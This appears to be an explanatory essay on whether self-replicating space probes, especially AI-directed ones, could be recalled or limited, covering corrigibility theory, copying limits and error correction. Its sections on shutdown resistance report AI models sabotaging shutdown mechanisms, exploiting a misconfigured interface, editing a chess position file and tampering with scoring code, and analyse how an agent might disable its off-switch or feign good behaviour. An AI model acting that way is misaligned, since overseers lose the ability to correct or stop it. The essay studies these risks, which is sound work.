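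Searches so far are better at detecting large-scale activity than small probes. Ivliev cites a survey that used data from the infrared space telescope WISE to look for galaxies where a civilisation had turned much of the starlight into waste heat. The survey found no obvious case, which is evidence against civilisations that use the energy of whole galaxies. It does not rule out a few small machines in each planetary system, because their heat would be undetectable at such distances.

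Paul Davies and Robert Wagner have suggested searching photographs of the Moon taken from orbit for alien artefacts. The best wide-coverage images show details about half a metre across, so a 10-kilogram probe might fill a single pixel. Ivliev would also search asteroids, stable orbits and the Trojan regions, where small bodies share a planet's path around the Sun. Telescopes show most known asteroids only as points of light, so they could not reveal a suitcase-sized object on one. A factory like Freitas's, which would dig up billions of tonnes of rock, should be easier to recognize if spacecraft had photographed the surface closely.

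### What absence could mean for people

The missing probes are compatible with at least five explanations, and these have different consequences for us.

Self-replicating interstellar probes may be impossible, or too unreliable to spread far. Every attempt might fail because a probe can't make all its own parts, ages too much in flight or can't slow down on arrival. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that accumulating copying errors would make every attempt fail. If probes are unworkable for any of these reasons, people will fail to build them too, and there will be no interstellar replicators to govern. A factory that copies itself on the Moon might still be possible, since it would not have to survive a flight to another star.

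Civilisations may be rare. Armstrong and Sandberg distinguish an early obstacle, such as the difficulty of evolving intelligence, from a late one, such as civilisations tending to destroy themselves before they leave home. We have already passed any early obstacle, so it has no bearing on our future, but a late one would be a serious warning. Ivliev places his obstacle before self-sustaining industry in space, which he guesses people might achieve in 50 to 200 years. We cannot tell from the absence of probes whether the obstacle is early or late.

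Other civilisations may have been able to build probes and chosen not to, or they may have released probes and kept them under control. Either would be encouraging, since it would mean that restraint or control can last for a very long time. But we would still not know how they managed it, and what works for a civilisation with one government and thousands of years of experience might not work for rival states and companies.

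The fifth possibility is that probes are here and nobody has found them. Finding even one inactive probe would show that they are feasible, and engineers could examine how it was made. Failing to find any will be stronger evidence that there are none as searches become able to detect smaller objects.

What we can infer from the absence of probes also depends on how many civilisations could have sent them. Suppose 300 civilisations had enough time to fill the Galaxy with probes, and we would have noticed if any had done so. That number is at the low end of the published totals that Wiley collected. If the civilisations acted independently and none filled the Galaxy, the chance that any given civilisation does so is probably below 1%. With 10,000 civilisations, it is below about 3 in 10,000. If ours is the only civilisation that has ever existed, the absence of probes puts no limit on that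 chance, and humans could still be the first to release them.

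## Why might an AI-directed probe be hard to recall?

Recalling a probe means making it stop copying, shut down or return after its release. The argument that this would be hard when an AI system runs the probe rests on five claims:

- Distance forces the probe to act without instructions.
- If copying serves the AI's goal, a capable AI has reason to go on copying and to avoid a shutdown.
- People may not understand a machine that an AI designed.
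- Copying multiplies any fault in the original.
- Nobody is close enough to intervene.

If all five claims are true, some machines will probably miss or ignore a recall order, and they can then rebuild the population. The claims are much more convincing for probes at other stars than for machines in the solar system, though some are weaker than they look even at other stars.

### What distance does and doesn't prevent

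Today's spacecraft can often wait for help. Hein and Baxter note that Mars rovers stop at unexpected obstacles or back away from them, and that a probe with a navigation fault can enter a "safe" mode until mission control sends orders. A probe at another star can't wait years for instructions each time something breaks, so it has to handle navigation, repairs and mining alone.

The decision to multiply, however, can wait for permission from home, because it comes up rarely and construction is slow. A probe 10 light-years away that needs 400 years to build its first copy could finish the copy, report home and wait 20 years for permission to launch it, adding only 5% to the build time. Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, proposes similar supervision. His probes first go to the 10 to 100 nearest stars, all within about 20 light-years, where they build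 uncrewed "colonies" that report their discoveries and receive new instructions. Each later colony reports to the colony that sent it.

The farther a probe is from Earth, the longer it must wait if it asks Earth directly whether to copy itself. At 1,000 light-years, an answer takes 2,000 years, five times as long as building the copy, so designers would be tempted to let the machines decide. Closer to Earth, people could still control copying even if they had to give up control of everything else.

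Signal speed is not the main obstacle either. Suppose people change their minds T years after a probe has left at speed v. In the next t years their signal travels a distance ct, while the probe reaches v(T + t). Setting the two equal gives the time the signal needs to catch up:

t = vT / (c − v).

A recall signal sent 100 years after launch catches the probe 11 years later if the probe travels at 0.1c, 100 years later at 0.5c and 9,900 years later at 0.99c. The delay is severe only for probes like the fastest intergalactic ones that Armstrong and Sandberg describe. An expansion front that advances at 0.02c is 100 light-years away after 5,000 years, and a signal sent then reaches it about 102 years later.

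### What every copy would have to do

A recall succeeds only if every copy receives the order, recognises it as genuine and obeys it.

A copy can receive a recall order only if it has a working antenna pointed at the sender, perhaps centuries after the antenna was last used. Barlow thinks present technology could send messages over 100 light-years, so his colonies would pass them from parent to offspring. Exploring the Galaxy this way would take about 1,000 generations. If each link passes on an order 99% of the time, 90% of the tenth generation receives it, but only 37% of the hundredth and about 4 in 100,000 of the thousandth. If every link had an independent and equally reliable backup, about 90% of the thousandth generation would receive the order. But colonies that share a design may share its weaknesses, so the backups might fail together.

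The probes could check that an order is genuine if the operators signed it with a secret key. Each probe would carry only a public key, which can verify signatures but cannot create them, so copying it into a million machines would not reveal the secret key. But some institution at home would have to protect the secret key for as long as the probes last. If it lost the key, it could never send another valid order, and anyone who stole the key could command the fleet. Barlow also warns that a system for updating the probes remotely would leave them more exposed to computer viruses.

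Barlow's scheme partly solves these problems by treating silence as an order to stop. Every 100 years, the nearest colonies send Earth the message "Shall we continue?", and if 1,000 years pass without a positive answer, they end the project. This would work even if people had died out or lost interest. But only the nearest colonies send the message, so their instruction to stop building still has to travel through all the later generations, and the machines have to obey it.

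A small amount of disobedience is enough to undo a recall. Suppose 1,024 machines, whose number doubles every year, receive a shutdown order and 1% of them ignore it. About ten machines remain. They need log2(100), or 6.6, doublings to replace the rest, so the population recovers in under seven years. In general, if a share s ignores the order, recovery takes

doubling time × log2(1/s).

Reducing the surviving fraction s from 1% to 0.1% adds only 3.3 doublings to the recovery. A longer doubling time delays recovery much more. With the 53.7-year doubling time of Freitas's seed, recovery from 1% would take about 357 years, unless the survivors sped it up by using the dead machines as scrap.

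Whether a second order would help depends on why the ten machines ignored the first. If their antennas had failed temporarily, they would be no more likely than other machines to miss the next order. A year later there would be about 20 machines, and a 1% failure rate would probably leave none. But if the survivors had a fault in their description that made them ignore shutdown orders, all their descendants would inherit it. The first order would then have left only machines that could not be recalled, much as an antibiotic leaves resistant bacteria.

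A shutdown command could also work only partially. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022) suggest in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* that, after a copying error, a built-in kill code might only raise a probe's death rate instead of stopping it immediately. If the probes doubled in number every year, the damaged code would have to disable at least half of them each year just to stop their number from growing.

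### Why a capable AI might resist shutdown

A machine can miss a shutdown order by accident, but a capable AI might also avoid one deliberately, because it could do nothing more towards its goal once shut down. Bostrom (2012) generalised this idea in *The Superintelligent Will* as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones. He was mainly concerned with superintelligence, or AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task, but the reasoning also applies to less capable systems that can plan and foresee a shutdown.

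A probe with a small goal might still keep gathering resources. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to keep checking the count, as long as each check slightly raises its confidence and sacrifices nothing it cares about. A probe that had to build exactly ten copies could go on mining for the same reason. Making the AI give less weight to the distant future would not reliably help either, because it would discount the resources needed to send a later probe as heavily as the resources that probe would gather.

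In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. He found a bias towards preserving its own desires, as Bostrom had predicted, and another towards choices that leave less to chance. But he did not find a general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. This weakens the claim that almost any intelligent machine would resist shutdown. It is less reassuring about probes, because their designers would not pick a goal at random but would choose one that copying helps achieve, such as exploring as many stars as possible.

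Wiley argues that greater intelligence would make probes safer, because a brilliant probe should easily recognise when one of its offspring is harmfully abnormal. He proposes a test: if we cannot imagine runaway copying by a group of brilliant and wise humans exploring the Galaxy, we should not expect it from probes. Much of this argument depends on the probes being wise as well as intelligent. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant probe need not share its builders' values. Wiley's test also offers little reassurance about recall, because wise human explorers might well refuse an order to abandon their work if it came from people who had never seen the place.

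### Could designers build an AI that accepts shutdown?

An AI system is corrigible if it lets its operators correct it or shut it down. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues set out four conditions. A corrigible system must tolerate attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably help with them. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage. It must also preserve the programmers' control when it modifies itself or creates new systems, so it may build only agents that are also corrigible.

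Soares and colleagues studied this problem with a simple model of an agent that has a shutdown button. Suppose a probe expects to score 100 points by copying itself and none if it shuts down. If there is a 10% chance that its operators will press the button, its expected score is 90. If it can disable the button and lose only 5 points, its expected score rises to 95, which gives it a reason to do so. Rewarding shutdown with 200 points creates the opposite problem, because the probe would then score more by getting someone to press the button. The researchers point out that it might do something harmful to make sure that happens.

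The proposal they analyse in most detail, called utility indifference, makes both outcomes worth the same. Let U_N be the score for normal work, U_S the score for shutting down properly, and a the action the agent takes before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. Its total score is U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

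E means the expected value. The term f(a) compensates the agent for the normal score it loses and cancels the score it expects from U_S. In the example, the probe now expects 100 points whether or not anyone presses the button. Disabling the button would reduce this to 95, so the probe has no reason to disable it.

However, the same compensation removes any reason to build copies that obey. Suppose that fitting the next copy with a recall receiver means losing one point of normal work. The probe expects 99 points if it includes the receiver and 100 if it leaves it out. If a recall order later comes and the copy fails to stop, U_S is very low, but f(a) rises to compensate, so the probe still expects 100. It therefore omits the receiver, however small the loss would be. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that writes software for automated construction machinery and will not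 give up anything to make the machines respond to a shutdown command. This failure is especially serious for a self-replicating probe, because almost every machine in the fleet is a copy.

The indifferent agent can also act as though pressing the button prevented bad luck. In one example, a coin toss is worth 10 points for heads and nothing for tails, so watching it is worth 5 on average. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, every toss without a press is heads, and the agent's formula gives an expected 10 points.

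Soares and colleagues doubt that adding penalties for bad behaviour would work, because an agent with a reason to deceive would look for methods that the penalties do not cover. In 2015 they concluded that the problem was unsolved. Researchers have since proposed several other designs, but they disagree about whether any of them meets every condition.

Von Neumann's scheme offers a partial solution to the problem of disobedient copies. His copier duplicates the description without interpreting it, so if the description includes a recall receiver, each copy gets one. An AI that ran the mine and the factory but couldn't edit the description would have no choice about including the receiver. However, Hein and Baxter expect the AI's main task to be adapting the probe's design to the materials at each star, which requires permission to edit at least part of the description. They also consider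 a Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites any part of itself once it can prove that the change will earn more reward by its current standard. It would not adopt a change that made it accept shutdown unless its current goal already favoured obedience. Hein and Baxter describe the safety of AI that can modify its own goals as an open research question.

Operators would also have to define shutdown. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent halfway through constructing a building should stop its heavy machinery at once, possibly endangering people nearby, or spend days taking everything apart. A similar problem might arise for a probe with a running reactor and a half-fuelled starship. If operators let the probe keep working until everything is safe, an AI that prefers to continue could use that permission to delay shutdown.

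### What AI systems have done in tests

Some experiments have tested whether AI models resist shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, gave language models simple problems to solve and warned them that their computer would shut down before they had finished. Several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, even when told not to interfere. Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated an early version of the test and found that the models complied once they were told clearly that shutdown took priority over the task. Ambiguous instructions seem to explain part of the behaviour, though not Palisade's later results. A probe ordered to stop before it had finished building a copy would face a similar conflict between its task and the order.

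In other tests, AI systems have gone beyond their assigned task. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024) describes a cybersecurity exercise in which the target system failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control interface on the computer running the test, used it to start a new copy of the target, and had that copy print the answer. In another 2025 experiment, Palisade told models to win against a strong chess program, and some altered the file that recorded the position instead of playing on. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that several models had raised their scores on programming tasks by tampering with the scoring code or finding the stored answers.

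These cases show that capable systems sometimes pursue a goal by means their developers did not intend. They provide little evidence about whether a system would resist shutdown, and none of the models built any hardware. The models ran on computers within reach of researchers, who could read the logs and end the test. People watching a probe 10 light-years away would learn of a similar problem 10 years late. But a probe has to mine and manufacture before it can multiply, so trouble would develop much more slowly than it does in software.

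### Hidden faults and tests before release

Automated design can produce machines that work for reasons nobody intended. Soares and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used a program that imitates evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design used tracks on the circuit board as a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A recall receiver designed this way could pass its tests by relying on some feature of the test building, then fail at an asteroid that lacks it.

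People would struggle to check a probe's design even if people had written it. Freitas's description of a probe is nine trillion bits long, which, printed as text, would take one person about 1,400 years to read without a break. Inspectors would have to rely on software, modular design and tests of each part, as they do for large machines today. An AI designer could help them by producing simpler designs and clear documentation, so using AI does not by itself make a probe harder to understand. The risk that nobody understands the probe grows if its owners accept a design only because it performs well.

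Accurate copying gives every machine the same recall receiver as the first, whether it works or has a flaw. Error-checking does not catch an original flaw, because it only confirms that a copy matches the original. If the first receiver is flawed, all 1,024 machines in the earlier example might ignore the recall order, instead of just 1%.

Because a probe may be hard to recall, testing before release is especially valuable. Engineers could build thousands of machines on Earth or the Moon and order them to shut down at random moments. If 3,000 machines in a row obeyed, the engineers could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 would disobey under the same conditions. To be as confident that fewer than one in a million would disobey, they would need three million successes. Such tests would catch ordinary faults well, but not faults that appear only after centuries of radiation.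 They could also miss what Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to resist correction.

Some theorists suspect that no test could ever be sufficient. Ellery discusses an argument that self-replication never halts, which connects von Neumann's constructor with the halting problem, the proof that no single method can determine for every computer program whether it will eventually stop. He answers that biological extinctions show that replication can end. They do, but they don't show that anyone can end it on command. The proof is also too narrow to support the argument, because it rules out only a method that works for all programs. Engineers can still choose a program simple enough for them to prove that it stops.

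### Would a simpler machine be easier to stop?

Replication does not require general intelligence, since bacteria copy themselves without being able to plan or deceive. Barlow expects a probe's decisions to require great skill at narrow tasks, such as identifying the material in an asteroid, and suggests that designers might deliberately restrict its intelligence. This would remove the most worrying source of resistance to recall. As Soares and colleagues note, programmers can easily make a simple system stop at the press of a button. Problems begin when a system can think of disabling the button or building machines without one.

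Even a simple replicator can be hard to eliminate, because people have to reach every copy. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who introduced the "grey goo" scenario of runaway replicators in 1986: "We have trouble enough controlling viruses and fruit flies." In the same article, Ellery says he is not convinced the scenario is realistic, since machines can spread only as far as their resources allow. He has nevertheless proposed a built-in copying limit that would work without an order from Earth.

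A main probe could also do the difficult computing for smaller probes that have little computing power, as Hein and Baxter describe. They present this arrangement as efficient but vulnerable to a failure of the main probe. The same dependence would make recall easier, because stopping the main probe's computer would stop every machine in that planetary system. This would no longer work if the smaller probes could build another main probe.

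### Could anyone intervene in person?

People at home can physically intervene at another star only if the probe replicates slowly. Suppose a probe travels 10 light-years at 0.1c, taking 100 years. News of any trouble on arrival takes 10 years to reach home, and an interceptor travelling at the same speed takes another 100 years to get there. It can arrive before the first copy leaves only if that copy takes more than 110 years to build. If the build time is 400 years, people at home have 290 years after the news arrives to launch the interceptor. If it is 10 years, the first copy leaves just as the news reaches home.

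The same distance gives people on Earth some protection. Centauri Dreams' *the ethics of unintended consequences* (2013) argues that if we lost control of an intelligent probe, it would at least be very far away, where it would pose the least risk to humanity. That is true for the first few centuries, but the distance does not protect anything living near the probe, and some of the probe's descendants could eventually reach Earth.

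People can reach machines within the solar system. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft deliberately hit an asteroid about 160 metres across, ten months after launch. But someone would have to find each machine first, and the machines would keep multiplying in the meantime. If their number doubles every year, it grows by almost 80% during a ten-month flight. Interceptors that destroy 20 machines a year can then stop the population from growing only while there are no more than 20 machines. Freitas's seed has a doubling time of 53.7 years, which is growth of about 1.3% a year, so the same interceptors could stop a population of roughly 1,500 from growing.

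Incomplete closure gives operators near Earth a simpler way to stop the growth. With a machine like Borgue and Hein's, they could stop sending microchips, without having to find the copies or get them to follow a command. Existing machines might keep running and use up their stock of parts, but the population would then stop growing.

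## Could a limit on copying be built in and survive copying?

Withholding microchips stops only machines that still depend on Earth for them. A copying limit is built into the machine itself and caps how many copies, or generations of copies, it may make. But each new machine gets its limit from its parent, so if a fault removes the limit from one machine, its descendants will lack it too.

### Counting generations

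Human cells have a limit of this kind. Telomeres, the protective caps at the ends of their chromosomes, get shorter each time a cell divides. After about 50 divisions they are so short that the cell stops dividing. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, proposes a similar limit for a machine's memory. Magnetic cores hold the machine's description, followed by a tail of extra cores that hold no data. The number of cores in the tail is the number of rounds of copying that remain.

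Each round has four steps:

1. The machine physically removes one core from its own tail.
2. A second counter sets how many copies it will make in this round, normally two.
3. The machine builds a blank memory for each copy, with a tail as short as its own now is.
4. It copies the description into the blank memory.

Ellery considers physical removal more robust than changing a stored number. In a slightly different version he described to Universe Today, the copier starts at the first core but copies only from the second onwards, so each generation automatically loses a core. Once the tail is gone, the next copy would lose the beginning of the description.

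The parent's tail has to shorten as well as the copies' tails. Otherwise the tails would limit the number of generations but not the number of machines, because the first machine could keep making first-generation copies forever.

If each machine makes two copies and then stops, the total after g generations, including the first machine, is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^g = 2^(g+1) − 1.

Ellery's machines each make two copies in every round until their tails run out, rather than stopping after the first two, so the total triples each round and reaches 3^g. The table shows both rules and the expected number of failures if the limit fails once per million copyings.

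| Rule | Generations or rounds | Most machines possible | Expected failures of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies, then stop | 10 | 2,047 | 0.002 |
| Two copies, then stop | 30 | 2.1 billion | about 2,100 |
| Two copies every round (Ellery's lunar fleet) | 13 | 1.6 million | 1.6 |
| Two copies every round (Ellery's galactic fleet) | 24 | 282 billion | about 282,000 |

Ellery puts the galactic fleet at 424 billion machines, apparently because he added up the totals after every round of copying and so counted the older machines repeatedly.

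With ten generations, the limit has a 99.8% chance of never failing. With thirty, some failures are practically certain, and any one could start a line that grows indefinitely. Ellery's lunar fleet would have about an 80% chance of at least one failure. Reducing that to 1% would require a failure rate of about six per billion copyings. To be 95% confident of such a rate, engineers would need to see roughly 500 million copyings without a failure, about 300 times as many as the fleet would ever make. Testing the counter separately would be much faster, but it would not show how the counter behaves inside a worn machine built by another worn machine.

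The second counter is a particular weakness. Ellery warns that it adds another mechanism that can break, and that a fault in it could cause uncontrolled copying, which he compares to cancer. In 85–90% of human tumours, the cells produce telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres, so they can keep dividing. A machine that gave its copies tails that were too long would have a similar fault.

He considers the scheme reliable if each machine makes only one copy per round, which removes the need for a second counter. Building a fleet of 1.5 million would then take 20 or 21 rounds of one copy per machine, instead of 13 rounds of two. If each machine builds its copies one after another, the 13 rounds take 26 build times. On the Moon, where travel takes little time, dropping the second counter would make growth both safer and faster.

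### Why a backup helps less than expected

Ellery's backup is a computer virus, stored in the machine's memory, that activates if the machine starts a third copy in one round. One version sets all the connection strengths in the machine's stored neural-network designs to zero, so the machine prints circuits with gaps. However, thin metal whiskers sometimes grow on electronics and could bridge the gaps. His alternative rewrites the networks so that they only output their own connection strengths and can no longer run a factory.

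In the example he gives, the virus relies on the second counter to detect the third copy. If that counter sticks at two, the fault allows extra copies and also keeps the virus inactive, so a backup needs its own way of counting.

Even an independent backup is less effective than multiplying the two failure rates suggests. A broken backup has no effect while the main limit works, so later generations inherit it unnoticed. Suppose the main limit and the backup each fail once per million copyings. The chance that both fail in the same copying is one in a trillion, which gives about 0.002 expected double failures over thirty generations. But by the thirtieth generation, about 30 machines in every million have a broken backup. Counting these, the expected number of lines that lose both limits is about 0.06.

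That is much better than 2,100 failures with no backup, but 30 times worse than the simple estimate. Testing the backup each time before the machine copies itself would remove most of the difference, but such a test is awkward when the backup works by disabling the machine's own computers.

### Withholding an ingredient or the instructions

A limit can also depend on something the machine must get from outside. *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, by Ellery and Eiben, proposes two such limits for a lunar factory. The first is salt imported from Earth, because sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon. The factory would use them to make chemicals needed for magnets, glass, silicone and sensors, and without magnets it could not make motors. The second is a supply of tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium, which all the factories would get from one central operation mining asteroid metal at the Moon's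 south pole.

These switches should survive copying better than a counter. A random error might disable a counter, but it is very unlikely to produce a way of making magnets without salt. An AI searching for substitutes, however, might find one.

The salt switch would also act slowly, because the factory recycles its salt. After deliveries stopped, existing factories could keep working with the salt they had and share it to start new ones. Better recycling would make the switch weaker, and the cost of shipping salt gives engineers a good reason to improve recycling. Ellery and Eiben add that central supply points would become bottlenecks as the fleet grew, and that the salt switch would not work on Mars.

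The metals switch has a similar gap, since a machine that can reach metallic asteroids could look for the metals there. Ellery accepts that neither switch suits an interstellar probe. He thinks error correction is the only safeguard from the earlier paper that would apply to such a probe.

Designers can also withhold the instructions. Ralph Merkle proposed a "broadcast architecture" for molecular machines, in which a central computer transmits the construction steps to machines that do not contain their own description. Copying stops when the transmission stops. Because every machine follows the same master copy, errors cannot build up from one generation to the next.

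For this to work, the machines must be unable to record the broadcast and replay it. That is easy to arrange in a very simple machine, but a probe with an onboard AI would have plenty of memory. Distance is another problem. Sending Freitas's nine-trillion-bit description over the thousand years he allows for a generation would mean transmitting about 285 bits a second continuously. At 10 light-years, reporting a failed step and receiving a correction would take at least 20 years.

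The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology, included both approaches in voluntary guidelines first drafted in 1999. The guidelines recommend that replicators depend on broadcast instructions, or on artificial fuels or "vitamins" that do not exist in nature. They also recommend built-in end dates and error-free copying of information. A self-replicating probe by definition breaks their central rule, which is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment.

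Foresight's *Self-replicating machines and risk* argues that self-replication is a poor criterion for judging whether machines could escape control or fall into the wrong hands. The outside inputs a machine needs seem a better guide. A factory that cannot expand without imported salt is less dangerous than one that can expand using only local rock, although both can replicate.

### Keeping the description accurate

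If a description is 10^12 bits long and the copier makes one error per 10^15 bits, copying will introduce an average of one error per thousand copies. Ellery and Eiben consider this error rate desirable for a replicator, but they describe one error per 10^9 bits as routinely achievable in space systems. At that rate, every copy would gain about a thousand errors.

Majority voting reduces the number sharply. The machine keeps three versions of the description, compares them bit by bit, and uses whichever value at least two of them share. The result is wrong only if two versions have an error in the same place. If each bit has a chance p of being wrong, the chance of this is about 3p², so a copy gains

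3 × (10^−15)² × 10^12 = 3 × 10^−18

errors on average. Over the 2.1 billion copyings of a thirty-generation fleet, voting would reduce the expected total from about 2.1 million errors to about six billionths of one.

This calculation assumes that errors in the three versions are independent. They would not be independent if one burst of radiation hit all three versions, if the same faulty copier produced all three, or if the circuit that counts the votes were defective. If just one error in a billion affected the same bit in two versions, the error rate would be about 10^−12 per copy, more than 300,000 times the calculated figure. To get close to independence, designers would need to store the versions apart and copy them with separate equipment. The machine would also have to compare them often, before radiation damaged the same bit in two of them.

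Other codes need less memory. A Reed–Solomon code, which spacecraft use for their radio links, adds 32 check symbols to each block of 223 data symbols and calculates them from that data. With only 14% more data, the receiver can correct up to 16 wrong symbols per block. Ellery and Eiben note that designers can apply one code on top of another to reach any error rate they want, given enough memory.

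Ellery's magnetic memory would be bulky as well as heavy. The densest type he proposes stores data in the pattern of wires through and around the cores, and holds 2.5 million bits per cubic metre. At that density, 10^12 bits would fill 400,000 cubic metres, and three versions would take up more space than the Empire State Building.

Error correction also conflicts with a generation counter, because the tail has to lose a core each time the machine copies itself. An error-correcting system that covered the tail would treat the missing core as damage and restore it, so the tail needs separate protection. Ellery and Eiben give a copying limit as an example of a function that could be kept in three copies and decided by majority vote. For instance, a machine could have three tails and stop when two of them had run out.

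They also raise the possibility of a design so brittle that any change to the description disables the machine. A machine that lost the limit through an error would then be unable to replicate. Most random changes to a complicated machine are probably harmful, but the limit is one of the few parts a machine can lose and still replicate, so designers would have to tie it closely to something essential.

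Exact copying would preserve a mistake in the original limit, just as it would preserve a flaw in a recall receiver. If the designers set the second counter to three copies per round instead of two, Ellery's lunar fleet could reach 67 million machines instead of 1.6 million after 13 rounds.

### Would errors end the line anyway?

Copying errors might act as a limit that nobody has to design. Kowald argues that they would eventually make every line of probes die out. He means manufacturing errors, which can accumulate "without a single bit being changed" in the probe's computers. A slightly inaccurate lathe makes parts for a slightly worse lathe, which makes parts for a worse one still, and correcting the probe's stored description does not prevent this.

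The idea comes from cell biology. Ribosomes, which build a cell's proteins, are partly made of protein, so they help build the next generation of ribosomes. In models of this process, the error rate settles at a steady level if the ribosomes are accurate enough. Below a threshold of accuracy, each generation is worse than the last until the cell can no longer make working proteins, which biologists call an error catastrophe.

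Kowald's model of a probe includes only the second outcome. A probe's working condition after n generations is

S(n) = q^n,

where q is the share of its function that survives each copying. The time needed to build the next copy is

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d),

where k sets the overall speed and S_d is the condition at which replication stops. As S(n) falls towards S_d, the build time grows without limit.

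Kowald sets q at 0.95, so that each copying loses 5% of function, and S_d at 0.1. Replication then stops after 45 generations. With stars 5 light-years apart, the probes never get beyond 225 light-years. Their spread slows well before that. At a cruising speed of 0.01c, they take 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light-years and another 114,000 to cover the next 100.

The result depends heavily on the 5% loss per generation, which Kowald chose as an illustration. At 1%, the same model gives a limit of about 1,100 light-years. At 0.1% the limit is about 11,500 light-years, and at 0.01% it is about 115,000, enough to cross the Galaxy.

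Kowald accepts that a probe could copy itself accurately enough to avoid the catastrophe, but argues that nobody would have a reason to build one. Higher accuracy means rejecting more parts and carrying more testing equipment, which makes each copy slower to build. Designers who live for at most a few thousand years would care mainly about nearby stars, so they would choose a probe that copies itself faster, even though its line would eventually fail.

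This is plausible for most designers, but it has to hold for all of them to explain the absence of probes. Kowald also has no data to show that the fastest design would fall below the threshold, since his curve relating accuracy to build time is only qualitative. In his model, all probes of a generation decline equally, but real copies would vary, and the best-made ones would keep replicating after the others had failed.

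Earlier writers discussed the problem mainly by analogy with life. As Nicholson and Forgan summarize it, Tipler answered fears of mutation by pointing out that evolution has no foresight, while engineers can design in protection from the start. Wiley compared the number of times probes would replicate with the number of cell divisions in a human body. Nicholson and Forgan object that one probe would contain many parts comparable to cells, along with complex software, so one replication has far more opportunities for error than one cell division.

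Ellery would protect the description with codes and control ageing in the hardware through reliable manufacture, testing and recycling of parts. Only the hardware measures address Kowald's argument, and nobody has shown that a replicating factory could carry them out. It may be possible, because a new tool need not be less accurate than the one that made it. Engineers on Earth can check lengths against the wavelength of light, which does not wear out. The factory would still have to build a working instrument to make this measurement.

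Even if Kowald is right, the catastrophe he predicts would be a poor safety limit. If each probe made two copies and there was enough material, 45 generations could produce about 70 trillion machines before the last ones failed. Wear on individual machines is also a poor limit. Freitas and Merkle expect a replicator to wear out or suffer damage after a finite number of copies, but the population still grows as long as each machine makes more than one working copy on average.

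### Probes that prey on other probes

An altered probe might also reduce the population by using other probes as raw material. A finished probe contains refined metal and working parts, so taking one apart could require less energy than mining. Wiley's objection that these hunters could not overtake the leading probes applies to the edge of the expansion. Two later models cover the region behind it.

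Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, simulated both populations around 500 stars. He used the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits. Leaving out travel between stars, the number of prey R and the number of predators P change as

dR/dt = b_R R (1 − R/K) − d_R R P

dP/dt = b_P P R − d_P P.

Here prey replicate at rate b_R, and a star's resources can support K of them. Predators destroy prey at rate d_R, turn prey into more predators at rate b_P, and die at rate d_P. In many of Forgan's runs, the populations rise and fall in cycles of about nine million years and then settle down. Varying the resources or growth rates from star to star keeps the cycles going, but large numbers of prey survive in every case.

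Forgan concludes that predators cannot explain why we see no probes, though with his basic values they remove about 95% of the prey. With those values, the second equation balances at R = d_P/b_P, or about 1,000 prey per star, compared with 20,000 without predators. Forgan had to assume the rates behind these figures, since nobody has observed such machines.

His predators can live only on other probes. In *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, Chen, Ni and Ong argue that a mutant would probably keep its ancestors' ability to mine. When they add a term for this, the predators no longer starve when prey become scarce, so they drive the original probes to extinction and go on multiplying at a similar rate. The total number of machines hardly falls, but the whole population would lack any limits or recall receivers that the mutants had lost.

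The three researchers also warn against a kill code that stops a probe from gathering resources when it can no longer recognise other probes as its own kind. Linking recognition to resource gathering makes it more likely that one error will affect both. The result could be a predator that feeds only on the original probes, which would bring back Forgan's cycles and end exponential growth.

They see this as a disadvantage because they want the probes to spread. Someone who wanted to limit the probes might welcome it, but could not count on the right mutation appearing, or on the predators never regaining the ability to mine. Predators designed for that purpose would be a second fleet of replicators that would also need to be controlled.

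### Changes that error correction does not prevent

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could preserve a set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. Human institutions drift because people die and their successors think differently. An AI system's goals could be stored as digital data, and the chance of losing that data falls exponentially with the number of copies, while the resources needed rise only in proportion. If later systems began to drift, the institution could restart an original system from storage and consult it.

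This is compatible with Kowald's argument, which concerns data rather than hardware. A probe could preserve its goals perfectly and still lose the ability to make a good bearing. The argument suggests that random errors in the description are the easiest part of the problem to solve. However, a fleet that preserves a well-chosen copying limit for a million years would also preserve a badly chosen goal for that long.

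Learning can also change a probe, because an AI that learns alters its own connection strengths by design. Error correction compares copies of stored data, so it protects the new values, once saved, as faithfully as it protected the old ones. A probe could therefore have an error rate of 3 × 10^−18 per copy and still behave quite differently after a century of experience.

Ellery and Eiben treat this as a separate problem and propose fixing the connection strengths before launch. They acknowledge that no two printed analogue circuits are exactly alike, so each needs some adjustment after manufacture. A machine that can make those adjustments can, to some extent, learn. A probe at another star would also have to adapt its methods to the local rock, and fixed networks might not be able to do that.

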